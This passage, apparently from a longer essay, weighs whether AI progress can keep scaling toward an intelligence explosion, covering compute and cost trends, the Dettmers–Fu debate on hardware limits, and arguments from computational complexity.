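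Over roughly the same period, the computation used to train leading models grew about fivefold a year. Better training methods and data also cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year, according to Epoch AI. Together, these changes increased effective compute about 15-fold a year, so each tenfold increase came with a gain of about 12 points on the index.

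OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later. At 12 points per order of magnitude, that gain corresponds to about 2.4 orders of magnitude. Thirteen orders of magnitude would be more than five times that gain and would take 11 years at the recent pace. Twenty-four would be ten times the gain and would take 20 years.

We shouldn't rely too heavily on these figures. The arrival of reasoning models more than doubled the yearly gain, and much of their extra computation goes into answering questions, which the calculation leaves out. The trend may not continue for even one more order of magnitude, let alone 13.

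The choice of scale matters too, as Ord warned. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a person would take. This length has been doubling about every three months, or growing 16-fold a year, even when the analysis excludes systems that cost too much compared with a person. Task length has therefore grown about as fast as effective compute, while the index has risen in a straight line, so whether returns to computation are diminishing depends on the scale used. Redwood's measure also has a weakness, because AI systems may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

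High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI staff's jobs. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index, but none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

### The same score for less

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply, which would not have happened if AI improved only through larger machines. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

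In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. (The score is adjusted for guessing; 81 per cent of the answers were right.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. If the whole drop came from needing less computation, a machine a ninth as wide could have answered as many questions.

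Some of the drop has other causes. Chips get cheaper, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new level of ability until competitors catch up. That would help explain why the cost of a given score falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first but only 32 per cent two years later. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the research, adds that developers may train models specifically for the tests, and that few users switch to each new cheapest model.

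*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a somewhat slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year, and attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. Even the threefold gain is a serious problem for the objection from size, because it requires no new hardware. It is about half an order of magnitude a year, and at that rate the 13 orders that Davidson and colleagues expect from software would take about 27 years.

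However, making existing abilities cheaper doesn't create new ones. *The Price of Progress* also found that the best scores often came from models that cost more to run. Cheaper models let a developer run more copies, but adding agents in parallel brings smaller returns than making one agent think faster. Lower costs help an intelligence explosion most if developers spend the savings on improving the best model.

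### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods that let AI models run on less hardware, thinks the practical ceiling is close. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he complained that people discuss superintelligence as if computation were abstract. A chip has to move data to where it calculates, which takes more time and energy the farther the data travels. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient but help less with moving data, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. He argues that anyone could build a chip with ten times the arithmetic capacity, but it would sit idle for lack of data.

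He says GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time changes, such as adding faster memory or using 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expected improvements to whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also considers the transformer, the design behind today's language models, close to the physical optimum.

Dettmers argues that linear progress generally needs exponential resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, AI developers got steady progress for steadily rising costs. Without better GPUs, the costs rise exponentially, and he expected scaling to last only one or perhaps two more years. A superintelligent machine would face the same costs, so he thinks it could fill gaps in what AI can do but could not set off an intelligence explosion.

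Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. Leading training runs use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and chips answering users' questions often use less than 10 per cent. Developers had also trained the models of 2025 on older hardware, before they could use clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips.

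Fu is right about wasted capacity, but eliminating the waste would only postpone the limit Dettmers describes. Raising utilization from 20 to 100 per cent would be a fivefold gain, about as much as training computation grows in a single year, and no real system reaches 100. The point about newer hardware was the better predictor.

The first of Dettmers's two years is now over, and progress has not levelled off. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 on the capabilities index in April 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 some 17 months later, a rise close to the earlier pace. Hardware kept improving too. When Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by 65 per cent in one quarter of 2026, their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. Epoch AI found that the world's computing capacity for AI grew 2.6-fold in a year, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.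 The second measure includes memory and communication between chips, where Dettmers expected progress to stall.

Dettmers was right on some points, including that the index rises in a straight line while its inputs grow exponentially. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023, and part of that growth comes from buying more chips, which takes money and electricity. If hardware capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the 11 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues allow for chips on Earth would last about 27 years. Dettmers would say that the economy will become unable to sustain that growth long before then, and he may be right. But he also warned that better software could make the largest data centres a poor investment. If software improves faster than hardware, the limits on size matter less.

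### Arguments from computational complexity

Some writers argue that the ceiling comes from mathematics instead of physics. Many problems become harder so quickly as they grow that even a vastly faster computer can solve only slightly larger ones. The writer Ramez Naam applied this to the design of minds. He argued that if designing a mind takes effort proportional to the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

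Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that the AI could copy itself and get 100 per cent. Its broader reply is that complexity theorems usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, which practical problems rarely require. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, but programs have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Small advantages can also have large effects. A chess program that would take 94 per cent of the points against the world champion would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

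Gwern also noted that some hardness results rest on conjectures that could turn out to be false. Later, in October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted one of the most important, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. The new algorithm doesn't make such problems easy, and P versus NP, the question of whether they have truly efficient solutions, remains open.
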